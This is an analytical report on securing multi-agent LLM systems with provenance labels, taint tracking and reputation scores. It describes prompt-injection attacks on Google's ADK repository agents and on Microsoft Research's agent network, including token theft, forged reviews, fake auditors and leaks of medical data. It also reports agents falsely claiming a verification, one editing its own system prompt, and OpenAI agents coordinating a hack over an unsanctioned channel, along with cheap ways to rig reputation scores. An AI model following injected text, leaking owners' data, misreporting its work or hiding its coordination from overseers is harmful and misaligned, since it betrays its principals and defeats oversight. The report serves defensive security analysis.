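Web pages copy each other, so their agreement can also be misleading when nobody has manufactured it. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) contains 100 scenarios in which several pages repeat a made-up fact that comes from one weak source, such as an anonymous forum post that admits to guessing. It also includes 96 matching controls with at least two independent primary records. A model erred if it presented the weakly sourced claim as established.

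Across twelve models, error rates ranged from 0% for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 to 96% for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o made the error 72% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 29%. The five models with rates of 5% or less accepted between 79% and 100% of the controls, so they weren't simply refusing to commit themselves.

A second test showed that some of the models had relied on an easier clue than the citations. Jiao and colleagues wrote all the pages in the same neutral style and changed only which page cited which. GPT-5.5 treated the claim as established in 4 of 100 cases when the pages shared one origin and in 93 of 100 when there were two independent origins. Claude Haiku 4.5, which erred only 2% of the time in the first test, did so in 68 cases with one origin and 75 with two. It had apparently reacted to the weak source's description of itself, and it would often miss a copied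 claim whose origin sounded neutral. Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Opus responded strongly to the citations.

Giving a model more information about the sources didn't always help. On 30 of the weak-origin scenarios, GPT-4o-mini still made 22 errors when the prompt listed which page cited which, but none when the prompt stated the type of source. The other two models tested this way also made no errors when the prompt stated the source type.

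The same problem appeared in handoffs. When asked directly, GPT-4o recognised the weak sourcing in 97 of 100 scenarios. But when it had to answer from its own written briefing, without the pages, it presented the claim as established in 76 of them. Attaching GPT-4o's own source label to the briefing reduced this to 3. When Opus supplied the labels, four cheaper models made no errors in 400 answers and accepted all 384 controls.

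The models largely followed the label instead of judging the evidence. When a weaker labeller wrongly marked 41 of the weak-origin scenarios as having independent sources, the four models presented the claim as established in 159 of 164 answers. One label can therefore protect several cheap agents only if it is correct, because they will usually follow a wrong one too.

### When a written label is enough

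The label in LaunderBench was text in a prompt, and a fixed English sentence worked as well as a structured data field. Hu's labels were also text, but they often failed. The main difference is that a program inserted the LaunderBench label just before the answer, while other models in Hu's pipeline rewrote the labels before that point. The LaunderBench models also had a simple rule to follow, and no attacker was trying to forge the label.

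A written label can therefore be enough when software copies it unchanged to the model that uses it, the developers have tested that the model obeys it, attackers can't write into the same field, and a mistake would be easy to correct. A research agent that drafts a supplier's history for the bookkeeper to read could meet these conditions. The payment agent can't meet the last one, because a model that ignores the label once can send money the company may never recover.

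Software should also enforce the label whenever attackers can imitate it. Louck tested attacks whose text contained forged confirmations. With no defence, 22.2% of the attacks succeeded, and 12.9% succeeded when a language model screened the memories for malicious content. None succeeded against the monitor, which ignores any claims an item contains about itself.

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* likewise relies on the platform's records instead of a note's text. Its software matches each detail of a proposed action to the memories that support it, so a note the user confirmed about one supplier can't authorise a payment to another. In the paper's synthetic tests, notes written by Qwen2.5-14B led to unauthorised actions in 93.3% of cases without a defence, and a filter for malicious prompts made no difference. With the platform's records intact, the software allowed no unauthorised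 actions.

An accurate origin label doesn't establish that an instruction is current. Suppose the bookkeeper asks for a payment and then cancels it, but the cancellation is lost when the system shortens the conversation to save space. The remaining request is still correctly labelled as the bookkeeper's, but the bookkeeper has withdrawn it. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) deals with this by having software check that the component authorising the action receives all of the user's messages from the session, in their original order.

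## Two 2026 cases of trusted agents carrying an attacker's content

Singh's experiments relayed false claims through a tool set up for that purpose. In 2026, security researchers found trusted agents passing on an attacker's content in two working systems, the public code repository of a Google toolkit and an internal network of agents that Microsoft Research tested. Neither team tried taint labels, so we can only infer what labels would have changed.

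### From a stranger's pull request to a privileged agent

Google publishes its Agent Development Kit for Python, a toolkit for building agents, in a GitHub repository. Anyone can propose a change by opening a pull request, and the maintainers used agents to help handle these requests. In *I'll Just Call You*, Lisichkin (2026) of Pillar Security describes how an outsider could use one of these agents to trigger another with more privileges. The flaw was in the repository's automation. An OECD incident record, *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* (2026), places the agents in the kit itself, which could wrongly suggest that every product built with the kit was vulnerable.

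A triage agent read incoming pull requests and could only view, label and comment on them. A more privileged agent could review code or follow a written prompt, but it started only when a member, collaborator or author posted a specific command as a comment. The triage agent posted from a user account with collaborator status, so a command in its comments could start the privileged agent, just as a human collaborator's could.

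Lisichkin rebuilt this arrangement in a separate test project and opened a pull request whose hidden purpose was to get the triage agent to post the command. The model ignored the first attempt because it had instructions to follow the project's contribution guidelines, but it complied once the request looked like part of them. The gate then started the privileged agent with a prompt Lisichkin had written.

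The privileged agent's configuration didn't restrict which shell commands it could run, so an attacker could take its GitHub token. With the token, the attacker couldn't change code but could edit other people's comments, dismiss review requests and submit approvals. In the test project, Lisichkin used these permissions to make it appear that a colleague had asked for an automated review and that the malicious change had passed.

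Within days, the maintainers added two workflows with the same weakness. One analysed issues (bug reports and requests) from outsiders, and the other wrote code to fix an issue when a trusted person asked for it in a comment. The analysing agent used the same collaborator account, so an attacker's issue could lead it to start the fixing agent. Lisichkin also found ways around the filter on the commands these agents could run, which exposed the bot's long-lived access token and a key to a Google Cloud account.

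The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The triage agent follows instructions in a pull request | Another researcher had already made Google's own agent post a harmless marker |
| Its comment starts the privileged agent | Lisichkin did this in the test project |
| The privileged agent's token produces a forged review | Lisichkin did this in the test project |
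| A maintainer believes the review and merges malicious code | Nobody tested this |
| Text in an issue leads to the theft of the bot's long-lived token | Lisichkin recorded a demonstration |
| An attacker uses that token to change the main code directly | Unknown, because it depends on the token's permissions |

Pillar calls this the first real-world case of one agent exploiting another in a production system. The production system had the weakness, but the full attack was not run there. Lisichkin reports injection attempts by other people across the repository, but no compromise.

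Google declined to pay for the first report because a maintainer would still have had to merge the malicious code, but it hardened the repository and credited the finding. The newer workflows were gone by July 2, and on July 21 Google confirmed it had fixed the second problem. It also told Lisichkin that code had to pass a further internal import and review before reaching its codebase.

### What a label would have changed at the gate

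A taint-tracking system would have labeled the pull request's text (untrusted, public) when the triage agent fetched it, because the text came from an outside account. The join would have given the agent's comment the same label. The gate is the natural place to check that label. The real gate checked which account had posted the command. A gate that required a trusted label would have blocked the comment regardless of the account.

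Blocking the comment would have been too strict, because the triage agent's job is to comment on strangers' work. But once the agent posts the comment, the label has to stay attached to it. A GitHub comment has an author and text but no integrity field, so the gate would need a separate record linking each comment to its label.

Lisichkin recommends giving agents their own identities with narrow permissions instead of human user accounts, which is simpler and provides part of the same protection. If the bot's account had no collaborator status, the gate would reject all its commands, including any based on trusted text. This amounts to permanently capping one agent at "untrusted", which seems reasonable for an agent that mostly reads text from strangers.

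The system has to check labels again after the gate, before the agent runs a shell command or edits a comment, because a real maintainer's trusted command can ask the privileged agent to review a pull request containing untrusted code. Approvals are harder, since reviewing untrusted code requires reading it. The safest rule is probably to treat the agent's approval as advice and require a person to endorse the change. Google came close to this by requiring a maintainer to merge each change.

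The forged review could still mislead that person. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* describes a similar risk with dashboards that tell users an "independent audit agent" has verified a result. A label stored outside the comment could show the maintainer that an agent had rewritten a colleague's words after reading a stranger's pull request.

Reputation would have been less useful at the gate. Collaborator status is a crude form of reputation that somebody grants once and that doesn't fall when the account misbehaves. A calculated score might well have been high too, because months of correct triage wouldn't have shown that an attacker could persuade the agent to post a command.

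A separate score for starting privileged work might have helped. If the triage agent had never done this before, the cap from the invoice example would make its comment untrusted. But that protection would disappear if the maintainers regularly let the agent start reviews, because it would then have a good record at the task the attacker wanted.

The outsider could also have a good record. In Lisichkin's scenario, an attacker first makes honest contributions and becomes known to the project. If the system used contributors' scores to set the initial label on their pull requests, the attacker's text could start out partly trusted.

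### Microsoft's network of more than 100 agents

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) reports attacks on a live internal platform with more than 100 agents. Each agent acted for a particular person, and some people had more than one. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-class models. A timer woke them every few minutes to post in a forum, exchange private messages, schedule meetings, send money and trade goods. They had weeks of shared history by the time of the test.

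The platform already had a reputation system, in which agents voted posts up or down and an agent with a low score lost access to some tools. It also made agents wait 30 minutes between posts and limited their use of tools.

To test how attacks spread, the researchers messaged one agent, asking for its owner's private wallet data and telling it to pass the request on. The message reached all six agents in the test group, and each one disclosed private data and chose the next recipient itself. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for over 12 minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. The victims' owners paid for more than 100 model calls. The test doesn't show how far the message would spread in a larger group.

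In the test of borrowed reputation, the attacker persuaded a trusted agent to post a false warning about another agent, then nudged a few others to upvote it and comment. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the agent that posted it. Others invented supporting evidence, such as a claim that the target had been "probing for access permissions". One agent called the thread a witch hunt and received more downvotes than upvotes. The attacker never posted anything, so its own score was never at risk. Low scores restricted an agent's tools, so a pile-on like this could also have limited what the target could do, though Microsoft Research doesn't report whether it did.

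The researchers also attacked the way agents check claims. They registered three accounts with official-sounding names. All three contacted the same agent about an invented audit and named each other as people who could confirm it. Many agents complied, though Microsoft Research gives no rate. One victim named five of its private contacts and summarised its conversations with them. Another ran a function that added the attacker's text to its system prompt, the standing instructions it follows. A third reported completing a verification that does not appear in the logs.

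In the last attack, the attacker told one agent that it was a second agent's "onboarding buddy" and should ask about the second agent's setup. The first agent wrote its own friendly questionnaire, which didn't mention the attacker. Over five messages, the second agent revealed its owner's disability accommodation, medical schedule, pharmacy and emergency contact, and the first agent passed all of this back to the attacker.

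### Agents that refused

Some agents resisted the fake auditors. One replied that "a chorus is not a credential", and another called the messages "social engineering by consensus". A few agents also grew more cautious over time without explicit instructions to watch for attacks. One regularly posted warnings about suspicious content, although its system prompt contained only a general instruction to protect its owner's private data.

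Another agent wrote a privacy manifesto that became a top post. Other agents later repeated its language when they refused attacks that had worked before, and some of these agents had never encountered those attacks. This is encouraging, but it's only a handful of observations without a comparison group. The norms also spread through the same forum as the smear, so an attacker might popularise worse ones.

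Better models may not be enough. In a separate post, Microsoft reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to prompt injection in a simulated marketplace, while GPT-5 struggled in the network test. The tests used different models and attacks, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the network. But the results suggest that doing well in one setting is weak evidence of doing well in the other.

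### Labels, votes and fake witnesses

The next table applies labels and scores to the four attacks. Microsoft Research published no individual scores, so the last column is an inference from what it says about the agents.

| Attack | Where the labels enter | Where software would check them | Likely reputation of the sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request that spreads between agents | The attacker's message (untrusted) and the wallet data (secret) | Before an agent sends the data or forwards the request | After the first step, the ordinary record of the previous victim |
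| Smear | The attacker's private message (untrusted) | Before votes and comments affect the target's score | Good, and perhaps rising with the upvotes |
| Fake auditors | Their messages (untrusted) and the victim's private conversations (secret) | Before the victim shares the conversations or edits its system prompt | None, since the accounts are new |
| Go-between | The attacker's request (untrusted) and the owner's personal details (secret) | Before the victim answers the questionnaire | The ordinary record of an agent that means no harm |

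Confidentiality labels would have done the most good. If a label restricts wallet data to an owner and their agent, software can refuse to send it to anyone else, even if the request is friendly or comes from a respected sender. The same check would have blocked the medical details in the victim's first reply, before they reached the go-between.

Somebody would still have to decide what counts as secret. The platform could mark everything owners tell their agents as private by default, but an agent that schedules a meeting has to reveal when its owner is free, so owners would need to permit such disclosures in advance or approve them one by one.

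Labels would have been less effective at stopping the request from spreading. An instruction to forward a message contains no secret, so an agent could forward it before opening the wallet. The platform could forbid agents from sending anything influenced by an untrusted message, but then they could hardly reply to each other. Microsoft Research suggests limiting how many times a message can pass from agent to agent, which would also limit the bill.

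An integrity check matters more than a confidentiality check for the agent that changed its own system prompt. FIDES treats the system prompt as trusted, so a stranger's text copied into it would count as trusted in every later conversation. The function that edits the prompt should therefore accept only trusted text.

The smear is harder to fix because it harms the reputation system itself. Labels that list contributors, like those for recalling a sleeper agent's work, would let the platform trace the 42 agents' comments to the same first post, and that post to the attacker's private message. The platform could then count the comments as one report instead of 42.

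But this rule would also discount an honest agent that had seen the target misbehave and said so in the same thread. An attacker facing justified criticism could exploit the rule by commenting early, so that later critics' comments also carried the attacker's label. Counting only what an agent observed before it read the thread would avoid this, but requires reliable logs of what each agent had seen and when.

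The fake auditors show a limit of labels that name accounts, because their messages would have three different labels and look like they came from three sources. Naming each account's owner would reveal the single source, if the platform had verified the owners. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a finding about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human owners for more than 1.5 million agents, an average of about 88 agents per known owner. The number of agents there is a poor measure of the number of independent witnesses, although the average doesn't prove that the owners were cheating.

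A reputation score would also have helped most in this attack, because a rule that gives newcomers little trust would have given the auditors' agreement little weight. The attacker could get around that rule by recruiting established agents, as in the smear. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* likewise notes that an attacker can compromise existing agents instead of registering new ones, and checking owners' identities wouldn't reveal that.

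All of these checks depend on software that monitors every message. Labels cannot follow data through a channel that the system does not record. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI agents used such a channel, an unsanctioned message board, to coordinate their July 2026 hack of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

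## Carrying labels and scores between organisations

Most of the systems described so far have one operator, who can log every message, choose the labels and decide whose scores to believe. When an agent buys from another company's agent, no single operator controls both. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes three settings: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations agree on common rules, or agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. In each successive setting, a single organisation can apply fewer of the controls.

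*Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) notes that each organisation keeps its own logs, and that legal and privacy rules prevent it from sharing them wholesale. Agents also can't easily verify each other's identity without an authority that both sides accept.

### A quotation from a supplier's agent

Suppose the invoice company's agent asks a supplier's agent to quote for 200 pumps. The reply contains a price of $18,400, an expiry date, a bank account and the label "verified". The supplier can sign the whole message with a private key, and the buyer can check the signature with the matching public key. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (Li and Xia, 2026) separates six questions about such evidence. The table applies them to the quotation.

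| Question | For the quotation | What a valid signature contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Did the supplier issue it? | Settles this, unless somebody stole the key |
| Integrity | Has anyone changed it since? | Settles this |
| Shared meaning | Does the price include tax? | Nothing; the companies need an agreed format |
| Policy | Does the buyer accept offers from this agent? | Only the supplier's identity |
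| Sufficient evidence | Is it safe to pay this account? | Only that the supplier's system named the account |
| Legal effect | Is the supplier bound by the price? | Some evidence, but law and contract decide |

A signature proves who made a statement, but it doesn't prove that the statement is true. If the supplier's agent had copied an attacker's account number from a poisoned email, the supplier's system would have signed that number too. A signature also doesn't show that the evidence is complete, since the supplier could hand over genuine logs and leave out the email.

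Li and Xia give the example of an agent that renews a cloud service for its employer. The cloud provider receives an authenticated request, but it doesn't know what the employee asked for or whether some text the agent read changed the task. The employer can supply a log, but it also controls that log. Li and Xia propose attaching signed statements from several parties to a fixed description of the job, and keeping conflicting accounts side by side. They haven't built this. The statements would let the provider see who vouches for what, but the provider would still have to decide whom to believe.

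The supplier should sign the label together with the data. *Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) found that unsigned taint labels worked within one trust domain but failed once they passed through a compromised relay. Signing alone wasn't enough, because a compromised agent could present a valid label that belonged to a different value. The paper's checker therefore ignores the lineage an agent presents and relies on its own record of where the data came from.

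That remedy is hard to extend to two companies, because the buyer has no record of what happened inside the supplier's systems. Yocam and colleagues also sign labels with a single secret key. Anyone who holds that key to check labels can also forge them, so the companies would need public-key signatures. The buyer can at least require the signed message to include the buyer's name, the request number and the expiry date, which stops anyone from reusing an old quotation. The buyer's own record of the data then starts when the data arrives.

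### Relabelling on arrival

The buyer can't simply adopt the supplier's label. Suppose the supplier numbers integrity from 0 for unverified to 2 for verified, while the buyer uses 0 for trusted and 2 for untrusted. If the buyer copied the numbers, unverified data would arrive as trusted. It needs a translation f that keeps the order of restrictions, once both schemes place stricter labels higher:

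if A ⊑ B, then f(A) ⊑ f(B)

The properties of the join imply that f(A) ⊔ f(B) ⊑ f(A ⊔ B), so the supplier can't get a better label by combining two items before sending them.

The buyer also needs a limit on how far it trusts the supplier's labelling. One possible rule, again an illustration and not a published system, is:

label on arrival = f(supplier's label) ⊔ limit for this supplier

With a limit of 1, data that the supplier calls verified arrives as partly trusted, and unverified data arrives as untrusted. The verified quotation could then lead to a draft payment for the bookkeeper but not to a transfer. The supplier can label its data more strictly, but it can't exceed the buyer's limit. A reputation score could set this limit, just as it set the cap inside the company.

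A buyer that doubts the supplier can protect itself by treating everything it receives as untrusted, but a supplier that sends a confidential price list depends on the buyer to honour the confidentiality label. The supplier usually can't check whether the buyer does so once the data has left.

A secret can also lose its label when another organisation sends it back. Suppose the buyer sends the supplier a confidential design, and the supplier's quotation repeats some of it. If the buyer labels all incoming messages public, as Microsoft's version of FIDES does with unlabelled tool output, it will treat its own secret as public. A safe rule would give each reply a confidentiality label at least as strict as the labels on everything the buyer sent in the same exchange.

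### ERC-8004

A buyer that has never dealt with a supplier needs a source for its limit. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes a public one. It is a draft standard for Ethereum, a blockchain (a ledger that many independent computers maintain jointly), and defines three registries.

- The identity registry gives each agent a number and links it to a file describing its services. The number is a token that the owner can transfer.
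- The reputation registry stores customers' feedback. Each record has a value, optional tags that name what it measures, and an optional link to evidence such as proof of payment.
- The validation registry records third parties' checks of an agent's work. A validator might rerun the job or verify a cryptographic proof, then post a result from 0 to 100.

Ethereum's *ERC-8004* is intended to match the check to the stakes, from ordering a pizza to medical diagnosis. A later version required an agent to authorise a customer before the customer could rate it. According to that version, Sybil attacks could still inflate scores, and the standard can't guarantee that an agent's advertised skills work or are harmless.

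The identity and reputation registries have been running on Ethereum since January 2026. In October 2026, *SoK* (2026) still listed ERC-8004 as a draft, and *AgentValve* (2026) described it as a proposed standard. The validation registry is the part of the design meant for high stakes, but Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, found none on the main networks of Ethereum or of two compatible blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base.

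When it does arrive, the agent's owner will request each check and, under the published text, name the validator, so a buyer would have to ask whether the validator is independent. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) suggests that a validator should publish a test that others can rerun, so that buyers don't have to trust its reported results. Rerunning the test would expose invented results but not a biased choice of tests.

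*Tempting the Agent* (2026) notes that the registry identifies an agent within the protocol, but not the person or company behind it. Feedback is attached to the agent's number, so a good record can pass to whoever buys the token. The record can also outlast the model that produced it. Mittal recommends that evidence expire when the provider changes the model behind an agent.

### How people use the feedback registry

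Xiong and colleagues collected every identity and reputation record on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They flagged reviewers as coordinated when the same account had first funded their wallets, directly or through a chain of other wallets.

| Measure | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
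| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Records with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting one record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

A shared funder doesn't prove that one person controls the wallets, since an exchange or a platform can fund many customers. But the flagged groups also tended to go through long lists of agents, giving each the same scores and tags, which looks more like automation than independent opinion. Among agents that also had other reviews, flagged feedback raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

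The missing evidence is less conclusive. A commenter on *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a forum analysis of the feedback network, suggests that agents may do much of their work together off the blockchain. Xiong and colleagues partly tested this on Base and found that only 6.2% of reviewers had sent the kind of transfer that agents' usual payment system requires. That check would miss unpaid work and work that customers paid for in other ways.

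Scores on the registry have the same translation problem as labels. Reviewers choose their own tags and scales, so the tag "review" on Ethereum covers both ratings out of 5 and ratings out of 100. A buyer that averages a 4 out of 5 with an 86 out of 100 gets 45, which is meaningless on either scale. Other tags record response times or revenue in dollars. For agents registered on several blockchains, scores on one blockchain had no significant correlation with scores on another.

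Manipulation is also very cheap. The registry's built-in summary is a plain mean, and the contract allows values far outside any sensible scale. To move an agent with n ratings and mean m to a target τ, an attacker needs one rating of:

v = (n + 1)τ − nm

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring the mean to zero. Limiting ratings to 100 prevents this but still leaves most agents exposed, because they have so few ratings. On each blockchain, the median agent with ratings on a 100-point scale needed only one more perfect rating to reach 90.

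A score of 90 out of 100 corresponds to the 0.9 at which the invoice company removes its cap. If the company took scores from this registry, an attacker could typically remove the cap for less than six cents. Tainted data would stay tainted, because the join still applies. The attacker could also spend the same amount to lower an honest competitor's score, and the company would then refuse that supplier's work.

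Little money depends on these scores so far. The median agent on Base had received $0.70 in payments that Xiong and colleagues could attribute to it, and they did not establish that manipulated scores had caused any losses. They recommend setting a fixed scale for each tag, combining scores with a median or trimmed mean, requiring evidence of a real interaction, and limiting the combined influence of reviewers who share a funder. The last two measures would make fake feedback more expensive, though an attacker could still pay for real but trivial jobs.

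ERC-8004 has no taint labels. A community draft from May 2026, Merlini Ferrão's *On-Chain Input Trust Boundaries for ERC-8004 Agents*, would have each agent declare which sources it reads and whether it trusts them. It would also limit how many agents a request can pass through. But the calling agent reports its own position in the chain, and the receiving agent treats any call without an agent identifier as coming from a human, who is exempt from the limit. A dishonest agent could avoid the limit by leaving out the identifier. The draft also puts its source label in the text the model reads, where a later summary could drop it.

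### Cairn's shared scale

Cairn, the rating service that Chard and colleagues built, avoids several of these weaknesses. Every rater uses the same written scale, from 0 for harmful to 1 for flawless, and gives the rating a weight w of up to 1. A rating s adds ws to the successes and w(1 − s) to the failures in a Beta score. After applying its three-day half-life to old ratings, Cairn pulls the mean μ towards 0.5 when there is little evidence:

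score = cμ + (1 − c)/2, where c = n / (n + 3)

Here n is the total weight of the remaining evidence and c is the confidence. One rating of 0 lowers a new agent's score only from 0.5 to 0.458. Under a plain mean, one perfect rating is enough to lift a new agent above 0.9. With this formula, an attacker would need 22 on the same day, which is still not many for a program that can create identities.

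The next table shows what happens to a supplier's agent that receives 20 perfect ratings and then no more.

| Days since the ratings | Remaining weight | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| 30 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

A supplier that quotes once a month would look almost unrated each time it quoted. The half-life suits online tools that thousands of agents use every day, but a purchasing network would need a much longer one. A longer half-life would make the score fall more slowly when a supplier's agent starts misbehaving.

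Cairn detected "persistent liars" almost perfectly, but those agents gave wrong answers while rating others truthfully, so the result doesn't show that Cairn can handle dishonest raters. Chard and colleagues separately tested slanderers, who gave every other agent a 0, and colluders, who gave top marks within their group and 0 to everyone else. Slanderers caused almost no false alarms while they were a clear minority, but as they approached half of all agents, Cairn flagged nearly every honest agent. Detection of colluding groups also collapsed once they were no longer a minority.

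On BNB Smart Chain and Base, more than 90% of ERC-8004 feedback came from flagged reviewers. If the flags are even roughly right, Cairn's formula would fail on that data too, because it needs a mostly honest group of raters.

Cairn also has to make bad experiences easy to find, and it did worse at this. When Chard and colleagues searched its records by task, the right tool or data source appeared in the top five results 65% of the time overall, but only 34% of the time when its ratings were mostly negative. A buyer therefore can't treat finding no warnings about a supplier as a good sign.

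In a field study, Chard and colleagues had a language model rate the quality of comments by 5,000 agents on the social network Moltbook. The ratings had almost no correlation (r = 0.02) with the agents' karma, the site's popularity score. They did not cover honesty in business, but the result is a reason not to import a score from another platform without knowing what it measures.

Cairn's common scale depends on one service to keep the log and calculate the scores. Two companies can use the scale only if both accept that service. ERC-8004 was designed for companies that have no party they both accept.

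### Two harmless answers that reveal a salary

Several correctly labelled messages can together reveal a secret that none of their labels covers. In an example from Ko and colleagues, an outside contractor asks a company's payroll agent for the highest salary in the AI research department, then asks the company's HR agent who earns the most there. The first answer is a statistic and the second a name, but together they reveal one person's exact salary.

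If the company has labelled both answers public, the join of their labels is also public (public ⊔ public = public), but the combination needs a higher label than either answer. The contractor also combines the answers outside the company, where no software tracks its labels.

Strict taint tracking would have prevented the leak earlier, because both answers come from the secret salary table and would start out secret. The leak becomes possible when the company declassifies them one at a time, for example under a rule that allows summary statistics to leave. Refusing all declassification would stop the leak but also block every legitimate statistic, so the decision to release an answer has to take earlier answers into account.

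Ko and colleagues propose a firewall model that reads the recent conversation across all the agents and blocks any answer that would break a policy when combined with earlier ones. They haven't tested it. In the salary example, one company owns both agents and could let the firewall read both conversations. But the contractor might wait until the first answer has left the firewall's window, or ask the second question under another identity. If two companies each held half of the secret, neither company's firewall could read the whole exchange.

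### Minimum-Necessary Communication

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *MNC*, start from what the recipient needs to know. Under their protocol, Minimum-Necessary Communication, each disclosure carries a contract with six parts:

contract = (purpose, recipient, permitted fields, lifetime, onward destinations, permission to store)

Software outside the language model checks the contract when an agent sends, forwards, logs, stores or retrieves the data. Anything derived from the data must have limits at least as strict as the original's.

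In one example, an agent knows when a user is free and why the user is busy at other times, but the coordinator of a meeting needs only one suitable time. The developer supplies a list of possible replies, from a full explanation to a single time slot. The software discards any that break the contract or don't contain enough information for the task, then picks the one with the lowest estimated risk. Here it sends the time slot, which the coordinator may use once but not forward or store.

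An extended version also keeps a ledger of past disclosures. Each new one costs as much as it adds to the estimated risk:

cost = max(0, risk with the new disclosure − risk without it)

Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of revealing the salary is 0.1 after the contractor learns the highest figure and 0.95 after the contractor also learns the name. The first answer adds 0.1 to the risk and the second adds 0.85, so a limit of 0.5 per answer would block the second. The limit works only if the payroll and HR agents share a ledger and the risk estimate accounts for what the two facts reveal in combination.

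Xu and colleagues tested the protocol with three small language models, on 200 scenarios each. In a separate comparison, they had their system release exactly the same text as a tool that only rewrites messages. The two protected the content equally well at first, but only the contract stopped agents from forwarding the text, logging it externally, storing it or retrieving it after it had expired. That difference is partly built into the comparison, since the other tool had no rules about later use. They also note that their comparisons with simplified baselines don't show that the protocol is better than FIDES.

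The result is the "minimum" only among the replies the developer listed. If they all reveal too much, the software has to refuse, ask the user, or pass the private calculation to a trusted intermediary. The protocol also assumes that its software controls every channel the contract covers. Between companies, the recipient runs its own systems, so the sender has to trust the recipient to follow the limits on forwarding and storage unless it can verify the recipient's software.

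The sender can still control the content of the message. The invoice company's agent can ask each supplier for its best price, rather than for offers near the company's secret price ceiling, and compare the replies with the ceiling itself. A supplier could still narrow down the ceiling over many rounds by noting which offers the company accepts, so the company would have to count those decisions in its ledger too.
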